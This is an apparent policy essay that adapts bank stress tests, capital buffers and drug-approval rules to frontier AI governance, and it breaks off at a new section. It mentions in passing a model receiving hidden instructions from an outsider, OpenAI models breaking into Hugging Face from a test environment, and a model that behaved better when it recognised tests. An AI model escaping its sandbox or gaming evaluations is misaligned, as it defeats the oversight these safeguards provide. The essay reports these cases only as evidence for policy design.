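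Anthropic told prospective shareholders in November 2026 that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what the entire insurance industry can cover, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in such a document, but the arithmetic supports the claim that losses could be this large.

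Insurance is most useful for the smaller accidents that deployers cause, but even there, insurers do not always make their customers safer. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, concluded in 2021 that cyber insurance had so far failed to improve companies' security as hoped.

### Asking a court to stop development

The groups whose complaint quotes Anthropic's warning are trying to use the courts where regulators have not acted. On 12 November 2026 the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, and that Congress has so far not regulated AI. The groups rely on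 California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows courts to forbid unlawful or unfair business practices.

Such an order would take effect before a catastrophe, so it would not matter that the companies could never pay for the damage. The plaintiffs can point to this year's incidents and to the companies' own warnings. But judges are poorly placed to supervise an industry through such an order. A judge who granted it would have to decide what counts as a new model and what evidence of safety would justify lifting the ban, with no technical staff and mostly the two sides' experts for guidance.

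Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a September antitrust suit that accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers. The suit could make developers wary of inspecting one another, which a shared insurance pool would encourage. Congress could remove this obstacle by exempting specified safety agreements from antitrust law.

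## Stress tests: could the economy withstand an AI failure?

A stress test puts firms, or a whole sector, through a specified severe event and measures how well they cope. Regulators can use one to find out what would happen to everyone else if a developer's model failed or somebody misused it, including whether employers could still pay wages on the day the model stopped working. Auditors and insurers won't find this out by examining the developer, however well they do it, and a capability evaluation establishes only what the model can do.

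An alarming evaluation of an AI model is weak evidence about the economy's resilience. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) cited a test by AISI in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took under 11 minutes to finish a reverse-engineering task that takes a human expert about 12 hours. The latest models had also completed simulated attacks on two company networks, which no earlier model had managed, but nobody was defending those networks. A supervisor can learn a lot about the models from these results, but little about whether a bank with a security team would keep its payments running. A model that passes every evaluation can also halt its users' operations by going offline.

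### How a bank stress test works

In a stress test, a bank supervisor imagines a bad few years, such as a deep recession with falling house prices, and estimates how much each bank would lose and how much capital it would have left. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Supervisors compare the remaining capital with risk-weighted assets, a total in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe one.

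Take a bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets and £11 billion of capital, a ratio of 11 percent. That is about what the Bank of England expects of the major British banks as a group, according to Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026). If the imagined recession costs the bank £7 billion, and its assets stay the same, the ratio falls to

(11 − 7) / 100 = 4 percent.

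The minimum is 4.5 percent, so the bank fails the test by £0.5 billion. The supervisor can tell the bank to raise that amount from investors or to stop paying dividends until it has saved that much.

In 2009 a stress test helped to end a panic. Investors suspected that any large American bank might be insolvent, so supervisors tested the 19 biggest. In May they published each bank's estimated losses and told 10 of the 19 to raise a combined $74.6 billion. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) note in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* that the test was widely seen as credible. They think the US Treasury's promise of capital to any tested bank that could not raise enough privately mattered a great deal. Without that promise, publishing a bank's shortfall might have started a run on it, and supervisors would have had a motive to find every bank healthy, which would have given investors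 less reason to believe good results.

European supervisors had no common backstop of this kind when they tested 91 banks in 2010. Only seven failed the test, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but within months the country needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks.

### The test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies at the centre of American housing finance, held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of home loans in mid-2008. Congress had created a supervisor for them in 1992 and told it to base a capital rule on a stress test. The supervisor took almost a decade to finish the rule. When it took effect in 2002, prominent economists estimated that a company meeting it had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency.

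Both companies reported far more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters the rule was in force. The government took them over in September 2008, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

Frame and colleagues rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three quarters of the companies' business. They found two main faults. The agency had estimated its model from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it, even though lending practices had changed. Defaults in the crisis were four to five times the model's forecasts. The scenario was also too mild. In it, house prices fell by 11 percent, compared with 18 percent in the crisis. Prices also rose for the scenario's first two and a half years, just when new mortgages become more likely to default.

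The test also covered only loans the companies already had. Most of the loans that caused them to fail were made in 2007 and 2008, so each quarter's result was out of date almost as soon as the agency calculated it.

An updated model that included facts such as borrowers' credit scores would have revealed the shortage of capital a year earlier. If it had also used the real fall in house prices as its scenario, it would have revealed the shortage at the end of 2006, almost two years before the takeover. The failure to update the model is harder to excuse than the mild scenario. Frame and colleagues point out that a scenario milder than reality does not prove a test was flawed, because a standard so strict that no company could ever fail might cost more than it saved. They suggest that the agency did not update its model partly because the law required it to publish every parameter, which made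 changes cumbersome. A legislature that wrote the details of an AI stress test into a statute would invite the same problem, and AI changes much faster than mortgages.

### What authorities plan for AI

The Bank of England will include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank confirmed this in its November Financial Stability Report. The test will examine how individual firms and the whole sector respond to disruption and restore their services.

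In Britain, an industry group simulated disruption at a global cloud provider in October, and an exercise planned for December will cover how financial authorities would coordinate if several AI-related incidents happened at once.

The Bank's July report describes three ways in which frontier AI's cyber abilities could develop. In the mildest, defenders stay ahead of attackers, and the main burden is constant patching. In the second, large firms cope, but trouble at a small shared supplier or a telecom network disrupts several of them at once. This could happen even without a successful attack, if a supplier shut down a shared service as a precaution. In the worst, unfixed flaws pile up, attackers exploit the same ones at many firms, and suppliers can't help all their customers at once.

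The Bank of England concludes that its tests should give more weight to many firms failing together. Andrew Bailey has asked for the same internationally, calling on firms and technology providers to prepare for "more severe scenarios", including disruption that hits many firms or a shared technology (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*).

To design such a scenario well, the Bank needs to know which suppliers the firms share. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), published in November, welcomes new rules under which firms must report on their important suppliers from 18 March 2027. Until those reports arrive, the designers of next year's test will have incomplete information. The committee also says that it wants the system to be able to contain disruption, keep critical services going and recover, but that it does not expect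 to eliminate disruption. That is a sensible aim, but before anyone can test against it, somebody has to decide how much disruption is acceptable and for how long.

The Bank of England handles the economic risks of AI separately. It can study them through a system-wide exploratory scenario, which examines how banks, funds and insurers would react to one another in a crisis. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a Bloomberg report from October, says that turmoil caused by AI is one option for the next such exercise, but that the Bank has not decided. The current exercise, on private markets, already includes a fall in AI valuations as part of a global recession.

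There is a good case for choosing AI next. The committee expects the largest data-centre companies to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, about 8 percent of all investment-grade bonds issued worldwide. Some AI companies also finance others in return for promised future revenue, which makes it hard to see who would bear the losses. AI shares fell sharply after the US midterm elections, and hedge funds made the fall worse by selling to reduce their borrowing, although little of the damage spread to other markets.

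It makes sense to run both kinds of test, because an operational test would miss these financial links and a financial test would miss an outage. At least one scenario should combine an outage with financial losses, since they could happen together. If a leading developer had to withdraw its main model for several days, for example, its customers would lose a service while its shareholders and lenders lost money.

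In 2024 the European Central Bank tested how 109 euro-area banks would respond to and recover from a cyberattack that damaged the databases of their core systems. Banks did not have to meet a capital threshold to pass. European work on AI is at an earlier stage and seems more hurried. In *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*, Clancy (2026) reported on 3 December that authorities were facing calls to develop "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by large technology companies.

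### Starting from an attacker, or from collapse

In a threat-led penetration test, hired attackers try to break into a firm's live systems using the methods of its most likely real attackers. Specialists first work out who might attack the firm and how. The hired attackers, called a "red team", then spend weeks trying to reach an agreed target, such as the system that releases payments. Only a few people at the firm know about the test, so its defenders react as they would to a real intrusion. Afterwards the red team and the defenders review the attack together, and the firm lists the repairs it needs to make.

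Britain has run such tests under a scheme called CBEST since 2014. In the EU, DORA requires the most important financial firms to undergo one at least every three years. Frontier models reduce the expertise, time and resources needed for sophisticated attacks, according to *When machines attack*, a Bank for International Settlements paper (Yong, 2026). A red team without a frontier model therefore no longer simulates a realistic attacker, and three years is a long time between tests. Business Quarter reports that the Bank of England is updating CBEST to reflect what attackers can now do.

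These tests find real weaknesses, which tabletop exercises rarely do. But a red team attacks one firm at a time, and no regulator would let it attack the live systems of forty banks at once to measure the effect on the economy.

A reverse stress test starts from collapse and works backward to its possible causes. For the bank with £11 billion of capital, the supervisor would ask what could cost it more than £6.5 billion, the most it can lose and still meet the minimum. British regulators have required banks and insurers to run these tests since 2010.

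The same method works for services. Suppose a country's card payments would fail if processors handling 30 percent of them stopped at once, because the others could not absorb the extra work. The three largest handle 12, 10 and 9 percent, or 31 percent in total, so losing those three would be enough. The regulator then looks for anything that could stop all three, such as a model they all use to screen for fraud. The method doesn't require anyone to think of the triggering event in advance, but its weakness is that someone still has to know what the three companies share.

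### Seventy-two hours without a model

A regulator could test dependence on AI by rehearsing the loss of one widely used model. In the exercise proposed here, 40 firms and public bodies use the same model for critical work: 14 banks and payment companies, 8 insurers, 10 hospital groups, 4 electricity companies and 4 public agencies. At 8 a.m. on the last Tuesday of a month, when many employers are about to pay wages, the developer discovers that an outsider has been sending the model hidden instructions. The developer immediately withdraws every version of the model.

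- Hour 0: AI agents stop in the middle of their tasks. They have sent some payments without recording them and left some hospital referrals half entered.
- Hour 3: Firms turn to their backups. It emerges that 26 of the 40 planned to switch to the same rival model, whose developer can take on only half of the extra work.
- Hour 24: A false rumour spreads that one bank has lost its customers' money, and withdrawals from that bank double.
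- Hour 48: The developer offers a repaired version that no outsider has tested. Each firm must decide whether to use it, but work done with it does not count towards a pass.
- Hour 72: The original model returns. Firms start on their backlogs and try to establish what the interrupted agents did.

The firms would simulate the 72 hours without the model, because nobody should take a live model away from ten hospital groups for three days. The simulation would use figures measured in the preceding weeks, when each firm would disconnect the model from one critical function at a time, for four hours, with staff ready to reconnect it. Electricity companies would do this on a simulator. The organisers would then know how much work people can do without the model, rather than relying on the firms' continuity plans.

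The test has to include the people who would do the manual work, as well as their managers. It also has to include the developer, its cloud provider, the rival developer, each sector's supervisors, the central bank and the national cybersecurity agency. Independent observers would record the times and check the figures.

The organisers would measure how much critical work each firm completes, how large its backlog grows and how many wrong or duplicated actions it has to correct. They would also count how many firms rely on each backup. This last count is the main reason to test the firms together. Suppose staff at each of the 26 firms can do 50 percent of the normal work by hand, and the rival model would do another 40 percent. Each firm would reach 90 percent if tested alone. But when all 26 switch at once, the rival model can do only half of the work they expect from it, so each firm gets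 20 percent from it and reaches 70 percent.

Backlogs prolong the disruption after the model returns. A firm that normally checks 100,000 payments a day, but only 60,000 without the model, has 120,000 unchecked payments after a three-day outage. If it can then check 125,000 a day, it reduces the backlog by 25,000 a day and needs almost five days to clear it, so customers would be affected for nearly eight days in total. To clear the backlog within three days of the model's return, the firm would have to check 75,000 payments a day during the outage. That is 75 percent of normal, which is a reasonable starting point for the pass mark.

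| Measure | Pass mark |
| --- | --- |
| Critical work from hour 4 onwards | At least 75 percent of normal, for each firm and for each sector as a whole |
| Backlog | Cleared within three days of the model's return |
| Wrong or duplicated actions by interrupted agents | All identified within one day of the model's return |
| Emergency care and electricity supply | No interruption at any time |

The third measure is easy to forget because a service can look normal again while its records are still wrong. The Dubai Financial Services Authority's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026) also discusses completing unfinished work and reconciling the outcomes as part of recovery. The 75 percent figure is illustrative. British financial firms must already set a maximum tolerable disruption for each important service, and a regulator could use those limits where they are stricter.

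A firm that failed would have 90 days to fix the problem and repeat the test. Until it passed, it could not give the model any new critical work. After a second failure, it would have to move some of its existing work off the model. If the firms passed when tested alone but failed together, the regulator would assign some of them to different backups, or make them pay the rival developer to keep capacity in reserve, because ordering each firm to improve its own plan would achieve little.

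The regulator should publish each sector's result within a month but withhold the names of failing firms until after the second test, because a list of firms that can't cope without one model could help an attacker. It should also follow the lesson of 2009 and have a remedy ready before it publishes bad news. A treasury can't supply spare fraud checks as it can supply capital, but the Bank of England mentions a possible equivalent, a "stand-in facility" that delivers a minimum level of service when a firm's own systems are down.

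### Would the results mean anything?

Real disasters seldom match the scenarios used in stress tests. The supervisor of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had a decade to choose a scenario and decades of house prices to draw on, and still chose one that was too mild. Regulators designing a stress test for an AI failure would have no comparable history to draw on.

The 72-hour exercise avoids part of this problem because it specifies a consequence and hardly depends on the cause. A firm has to do much the same things whether the model disappears because of an attack, a court order or the developer's bankruptcy. But the exercise does not cover a model that keeps running and makes errors that are hard to notice. Forty firms might approve bad loans for three weeks before anyone noticed, and manual capacity would not help firms that did not know they needed it. A separate test is needed, in which organisers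 plant errors in copies of the firms' data and time how long staff take to find them. Reverse stress tests can suggest further scenarios. These tests would reveal little about a catastrophe such as an engineered pathogen, where the number of deaths would depend far more on public health systems than on how well firms manage without a model.

False assurance is a more serious worry, because passing a test can increase the risk if firms and supervisors then relax. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed their stress tests for six years. The results of an AI test could become outdated even faster, because firms that rely on a model tend to need fewer people who can do the work manually. Suppose a firm's staff can handle 75 percent of normal volume today, and the firm then halves that team. Its manual capacity falls to about 37 percent, although the model, the software and the continuity plan are unchanged.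 A test based on today's staffing would miss that drop, much as a test of only the loans already on a lender's books misses the risk from new loans.

A pass in a stress test should expire after a year, or sooner if the firm gives the model much more work or cuts the staff who would replace it. The regulator should publish the pass marks but keep the scenario and exact date secret, so that firms cannot bring in extra staff for the test. It should also report the results as figures, because "kept 78 percent of payments running for three days" is harder to mistake for a guarantee of safety than "passed".

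The hardest objection to answer is that AI has no agreed equivalent of capital. Capital can absorb almost any loss, whatever the cause, so a bank stress test can calculate how much a bank needs, and the regulator can order it to raise any shortfall. Nagaraj and Lee argue that there is nothing comparable for AI agents. In their framework, a risk measurement produces a set of acceptable combinations of safeguards instead of a single sum.

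For the loss of a service, spare capacity is a fairly close equivalent to bank capital. A regulator can measure it, set a minimum and order a firm to add more. But unlike money, it can't be moved freely between uses. Nurses who can process referrals by hand cannot settle payments, so a country's spare capacity has no meaningful total, and each service needs its own standard. A shortfall also takes much longer to fix, since a bank can sell shares in days but a hospital may need months to hire and train staff.

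Spare capacity does not help against irreversible harm, such as the publication of stolen medical records. A regulator who wants a margin of safety against such harm has to require it before the model is in use.

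## Safety buffers that grow with the risk

Bank supervisors require banks to have a margin of safety in advance, with a larger margin for those that take more risk. Under a similar safety buffer for AI, the more harm a model could do, the more testing, security and restrictions on use its developer would need to have in place before using it.

### How bank capital rules follow risk

Under Basel III, the international standard that followed the 2008 crisis, every loan has a risk weight. A loan to a company without a credit rating usually has a weight of 100 percent, and an ordinary mortgage for 70 percent of a home's value has a weight of 30 percent. A bank with £100 million of each therefore has £130 million of risk-weighted assets. At the minimum capital ratio of 4.5 percent, the company loans require £4.5 million of capital and the mortgages £1.35 million. If the bank replaces its mortgages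 with company loans, the requirement rises automatically.

Banks must also hold a buffer of 2.5 percent on top of the minimum. A bank that dips into this buffer can keep operating, but it has to limit dividends and bonuses until it rebuilds the buffer.

Risk weights have a weakness in a boom. Few borrowers default, so loans look safest just when banks are lending too freely. The countercyclical buffer corrects for this by rising when lending grows unusually fast across a whole country. National authorities start from the credit-to-GDP gap, which is how far private debt, as a share of national income, has risen above its long-run trend. The Basel guide suggests no extra buffer for a gap below 2 percentage points and 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets for a gap of 10 or more. In between, the buffer rises in a straight line, so a gap of 6 points gives

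(6 − 2) / (10 − 2) × 2.5 = 1.25 percent.

Authorities may choose another figure but must explain their choice publicly. In a crisis they can release the buffer immediately so that banks keep lending, as the Bank of England did in March 2020 when it cut the British buffer rate from 1 percent to zero.

### Mehta's four measures

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts these rules to frontier models that developers use internally, which most AI laws barely cover. One layer of the proposal handles reports of danger, much like the early warning system of finders, coordinators and defenders. The other sets safety buffers using three measures for each model and one for the whole sector.

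Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how far damage could spread if a model acted against its developer's intentions:

ECAR = C × A × R.

C is the compute used to train the model. A is its autonomy, from 0 for a model that cannot act to 1 for the most autonomous system yet seen in the sector. R is its reach, which compares the users and systems it could affect with those of the most widely deployed model.

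A model trained with 10²⁶ operations, with autonomy of 0.6 and reach of 0.3, scores 1.8 × 10²⁵. If its developer connects it to many more systems and its reach rises to 0.9, the score triples to 5.4 × 10²⁵, even though the model is unchanged. Mehta's strictest tier begins at 5 × 10²⁵, so the new connections would put the model in it. A threshold based only on training compute would not reflect this change.

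A model sealed in a test environment has almost no reach and would score close to zero. Mehta therefore gives highly capable models a small minimum value for reach. A small minimum may be too low, given that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were in a test environment at the time.

Cumulative Red-Team Hours count the time experts have spent attacking the model to find its faults. Each team's hours are multiplied by one weight for its independence and another for its access to the model. Full access to the model's internals has a weight of 1.0, fine-tuning 0.7, queries with raised usage limits 0.4 and ordinary queries 0.2. If two teams are equally independent, a thousand hours of ordinary queries count as much as 200 hours with full access.

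That exchange rate overvalues queries, because a team can miss some behaviour no matter how many hours it spends querying the model. A regulator could fix this by requiring a minimum number of hours at each level of access.

The third metric, the Alignment Robustness Score, runs from 0 to 1. It measures how consistently a model refuses harmful requests, follows its rules and uses its tools with restraint when testers put it under pressure or in unfamiliar situations. Mehta describes what goes into the score but gives no formula.

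The Capability Surge Index serves the same purpose as the credit-to-GDP gap. It tracks how fast the combined ECAR of the most important developers is rising, along with results from dangerous-capability tests and progress on standard tasks for AI agents. When the index rises quickly, requirements tighten for everyone. The regulator would make the final decision but would have to justify it publicly against the index. A single alarming test result could also immediately trigger tighter controls on a model.

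| Measure | Threshold in Mehta's example | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effective Compute-at-Risk | Strictest tier from 5 × 10²⁵ | More time and money for safety, more independent audits |
| Red-team hours | At least 1,000 weighted hours in that tier | Below it, a larger buffer and compulsory independent evaluation |
| Robustness score | At least 0.75 in that tier | Below it, more testing, an independent audit and a cap on how fast use can grow |
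| Capability Surge Index | None given | Tighter requirements across the sector |

Regulators would turn the buffers into practical limits, such as cutting a model off from parts of the network or restricting its tools. Mehta does not tie each of these limits to a single measure. Developers whose failure would have wide effects would face stricter requirements for all their models.

### A worked case

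Mehta applies the measures to an imaginary "Model X", a research agent that about 400 of a developer's own researchers use. Training it took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, three times as many as the model in the example above, and it has slightly more autonomy, at 0.70. Its reach is only 0.15, though it can write to a system that feeds code to the company's products. These figures give a score of 3.15 × 10²⁵, which is below the strictest tier.

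However, the developer has disclosed only part of what the model can do with its tools, so the evaluators give ranges. Autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and reach as high as 0.25. Mehta uses the top of each range, which raises the score to 6.4 × 10²⁵ and puts Model X in the strictest tier. A developer that reveals less therefore gets a higher score. This is a good rule, but the example doesn't quite work as Mehta presents it. If the developer disclosed everything about the tools and settled autonomy at 0.70, the score would still be 5.25 × 10²⁵. To leave the strictest tier, the developer would also have to show that the model's reach is limited.

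Model X has had 1,680 hours of red-teaming, but they shrink to 588 once weighted:

| Team | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's own staff | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |

The model's robustness score is 0.62, because it refuses harmful requests reliably in short tests but less reliably in long tasks. It therefore falls short on both measures. The developer would have to stop the model from writing to the code system until an independent audit, block its outgoing connections except to an approved list, and give it no new users or tools. Independent evaluators would then test it before anyone reconsidered its tier.

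### Numbers that nobody has tested

All the weights and thresholds above are placeholders that Mehta has not calibrated. The paper contains no experiments, and Mehta proposes a voluntary pilot with simulated emergencies as the next step. Mehta also acknowledges the objection that the ratios and tiers could appear rigorous and so give false assurance.

The design measures autonomy and reach relative to the leading system in the sector, which creates a problem that better data would not fix. Suppose a rival builds an agent twice as autonomous as any before it. The model with autonomy of 0.6 now has autonomy of 0.3, and its score halves to 9 × 10²⁴, although its abilities have not changed. If every developer's models become twice as autonomous together, no score changes. The main input to the surge index would then not reflect the surge in autonomy, which would show up only in the test results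 and agent tasks. Measured risk would look too low in a boom, which is the error that the countercyclical buffer corrects in banking. Regulators could solve this with a fixed scale that sets the most autonomous system of 2026 at 1 and lets later systems score higher.

ECAR also has the same problems as counting compute. The small distilled model described earlier, trained with 6 × 10²³ operations, would score only about 1/80 of the threshold for the strictest tier, even with maximum autonomy and reach.

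The case for relaxing requirements in quiet periods is weaker for AI than for banks. Banks need to be able to draw on their buffers in a crisis, because a shortage of loans would make the crisis worse. A powerful model already in use stays just as dangerous when progress slows, and its reach may still be growing. Mehta argues that rules which visibly relax are more likely to survive changes of government. That is a fair point, but it only supports relaxing the extra requirements added during a surge.

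### Gaming, and the output floor

Large banks may use their own models to estimate risk, and a low estimate saves a bank money by letting it hold less capital. WOCCU's *Agreement Reached on the Finalisation of the Basel III Framework* explains that Basel limits this with an output floor, which stops a bank's own models from bringing its risk-weighted assets below 72.5 percent of the standard calculation. If a bank's models put its risk-weighted assets at £60 billion and the standard calculation puts them at £100 billion, the bank must use £72.5 billion. With a minimum capital requirement of 4.5 percent, it must then hold about £3.26 billion in capital instead of £2.7 billion.

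According to Basel Committee figures in *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks*, the floor constrained 6 percent of banks at the end of 2021 and should constrain about 24 percent by 2028. Euromoney's *Banks breathe a little sigh of relief as Basel III is completed* reports that disagreement over the floor's level delayed the completion of Basel III by a year. Regulators agreed on it in December 2017, but the timetable from the Bank for International Settlements starts at 50 percent in 2023 and reaches 72.5 percent only in 2028. The process took this long even though banks and regulators already measured the quantity involved in the same currency.

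Mehta proposes a similar floor for ECAR, based on standard tables that any trained evaluator would apply in the same way. Developers would publish both their own score and the standard one, and auditors could check them. Suppose a developer claims autonomy of 0.3 and reach of 0.1 for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, which gives a score of 3 × 10²⁴. If the standard table gives 0.6 and 0.3, the standard score is 1.8 × 10²⁵, and a 72.5 percent floor would raise the developer's score to 1.3 × 10²⁵. How well the floor works therefore depends on the quality of the table.

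Bank supervisors can check a standard risk weight against decades of defaults, but autonomy has no natural unit, and there is no record of catastrophes to show whether a model scored at 0.6 is twice as dangerous as one at 0.3. Regulators could still build a usable table from facts that an inspector can verify, such as whether a model can spend money, run code without review or work for a day before a person checks it, and how many users and systems it reaches. Two inspectors would then arrive at roughly the same score, and developers could not choose flattering assumptions. A floor could therefore limit dishonest scoring even though the quantity is disputed, but regulators would still not know whether the score measures danger.

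Even a floor against dishonesty seems unlikely to work for the robustness score. The standard calculation would be a common set of tests, and a model that recognises the tests can behave better than usual, as Claude Fable 5.2 did in the cheating experiment.

Red-team hours are the easiest measure for a developer to raise by spending money. Model X is 412 weighted hours short of the threshold. Its developer could make that up with 1,373 hours from its own staff, or about nine people working for a month, whether or not they found anything. Hours are even less informative when software does the attacking. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company built an automated red-teaming system and compared its findings with those of outsiders who were paid for the flaws they found. Findings are a better measure than hours, although here Anthropic both set the goal and judged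 whether it had met it.

Given these problems, a regulator would do better to attach the controls to the verifiable facts. For example, it could require an independent audit of any model that can change a company's production code without human review, whatever the model's score. ECAR would still help the regulator decide which models to inspect first.

Others have looked for a single number that is harder to manipulate. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports the idea but points out that a developer could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly and so stay within the limit. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen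 and Dean, 2026) instead proposes that auditors verify how each company divides its computing power, with a cap on the share that goes to making models more capable. The paper roughly estimates that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. Auditors can count chips more easily than they can measure autonomy, but companies would have a reason to label capability research as safety research.

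### Limits that companies set for themselves

AI developers already have voluntary rules that resemble buffers. Anthropic published the first set, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar rules, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund. Anthropic's policy linked each dangerous level of capability to a set of safeguards. The company said it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

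The early policy included a numerical buffer. Anthropic tested its models at every fourfold increase in effective compute and aimed to leave a sixfold margin between a model that passed and the dangerous level, so that another test would come before a model reached that level. It dropped the figure in October 2024 because, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. Setting Mehta's thresholds would be difficult for the same reason.

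In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the implied promise to pause. It kept its existing safeguards but moved many of the stronger ones it had planned into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its models had approached some thresholds without clearly crossing them. A long laboratory trial of biological risk gave ambiguous results, and by then more powerful models had appeared. One company might also be unable to achieve some of the highest safeguards alone. Finally, Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

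Anthropic still says it will delay development in two situations. In the first, it has a clear lead with a highly capable model but cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and its own precautions fall short of theirs. Both depend on knowing what rivals are doing in private, so they may rarely apply.

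Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more positively. The old promise had an escape clause in a footnote and gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. The new policy adds regular risk reports that cover some internal models and a public list of safety goals. Their main remaining concern is that Anthropic sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the published reports. They also worry that other companies will weaken their promises without becoming more open.

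The concern about self-assessment seems right. Anthropic's website listed version 3.4 of the policy by July, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. The changes may well have been improvements, but a buffer that a company can revise itself gives outsiders much less assurance than a capital requirement, which a bank cannot revise.

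### The training delay of November 2026

Anthropic did slow down later that year. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company postponed the main training of its next model from November by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to projects such as alignment. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research into more capable ones.

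The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a median estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is so small because the rest of the company's research would continue. The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept to it as AI took over AI research, postponing full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During the wait, researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

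*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thinks the 14-day wait is absurdly short, and compares Anthropic to a driver near a cliff in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

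Both can be right, because six weeks may cost a company a lot and still hardly change when dangerous AI arrives. The forecast also measures only lost time. If the 100 reassigned people spent those six weeks on safety, they would do about twelve person-years of work, and the next model could be safer even if it arrived on nearly the same date. Delay is therefore a poor measure of the buffer's value, just as reduced lending is a poor measure of the value of a bank's buffer. The more serious weakness is that Anthropic decides when its security and alignment are good enough for training to begin. A regulator could require a developer to state its tests in advance and have an outsider confirm the results.

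Competition limits how long any one company will wait. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies describe intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone, and ask the US government to support international work on tools for slowing down together. A sector-wide buffer would ease that pressure within a country because it would tighten for every covered developer at the same time. Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise to pause is therefore a strong argument for something like Mehta's surge index, even if the index needs a different scale.

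## Approval before release

Approval regulation bans a developer from releasing a model, and in stricter versions from even training it, until a regulator has judged the evidence for its safety. A safety buffer, by contrast, sets the conditions a developer must meet to keep a model in use. *Certified Safe* (2024), the most detailed proposal for approval regulation, adds that the evidence must come from experiments on the product itself.

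Several milder arrangements look similar. The easiest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the government never replies.

| Regime | What the developer does | If the government never replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registration | Gives its name and basic facts about the model | It may release |
| Notification | Tells the regulator in advance, and may have to wait a set time | It may release when the wait ends |
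| Voluntary testing | Lets government testers examine the model, if it chooses | It may release |
| Approval | Submits evidence of safety | It may not release |

American drug law moved from notification to approval. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine for throat infections after testing only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The medicine contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. Congress then required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but they could sell it if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within 60 days. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept the sedative thalidomide off the market only by repeatedly finding the application incomplete. After thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects abroad, Congress passed a law in 1962 requiring companies to get the FDA's approval before selling a new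 drug.

The 1962 change in drug regulation shifted the burden of proof to companies. Unanswered questions about a drug had usually worked in the company's favour, but now they worked against it. A similar shift would matter a great deal for AI, where evidence is often unclear. When Anthropic's laboratory trial of biological risk gave ambiguous results, the company decided for itself how to interpret them. Under approval regulation, it would have had to resolve the ambiguity before releasing the model.

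### What a safety case contains

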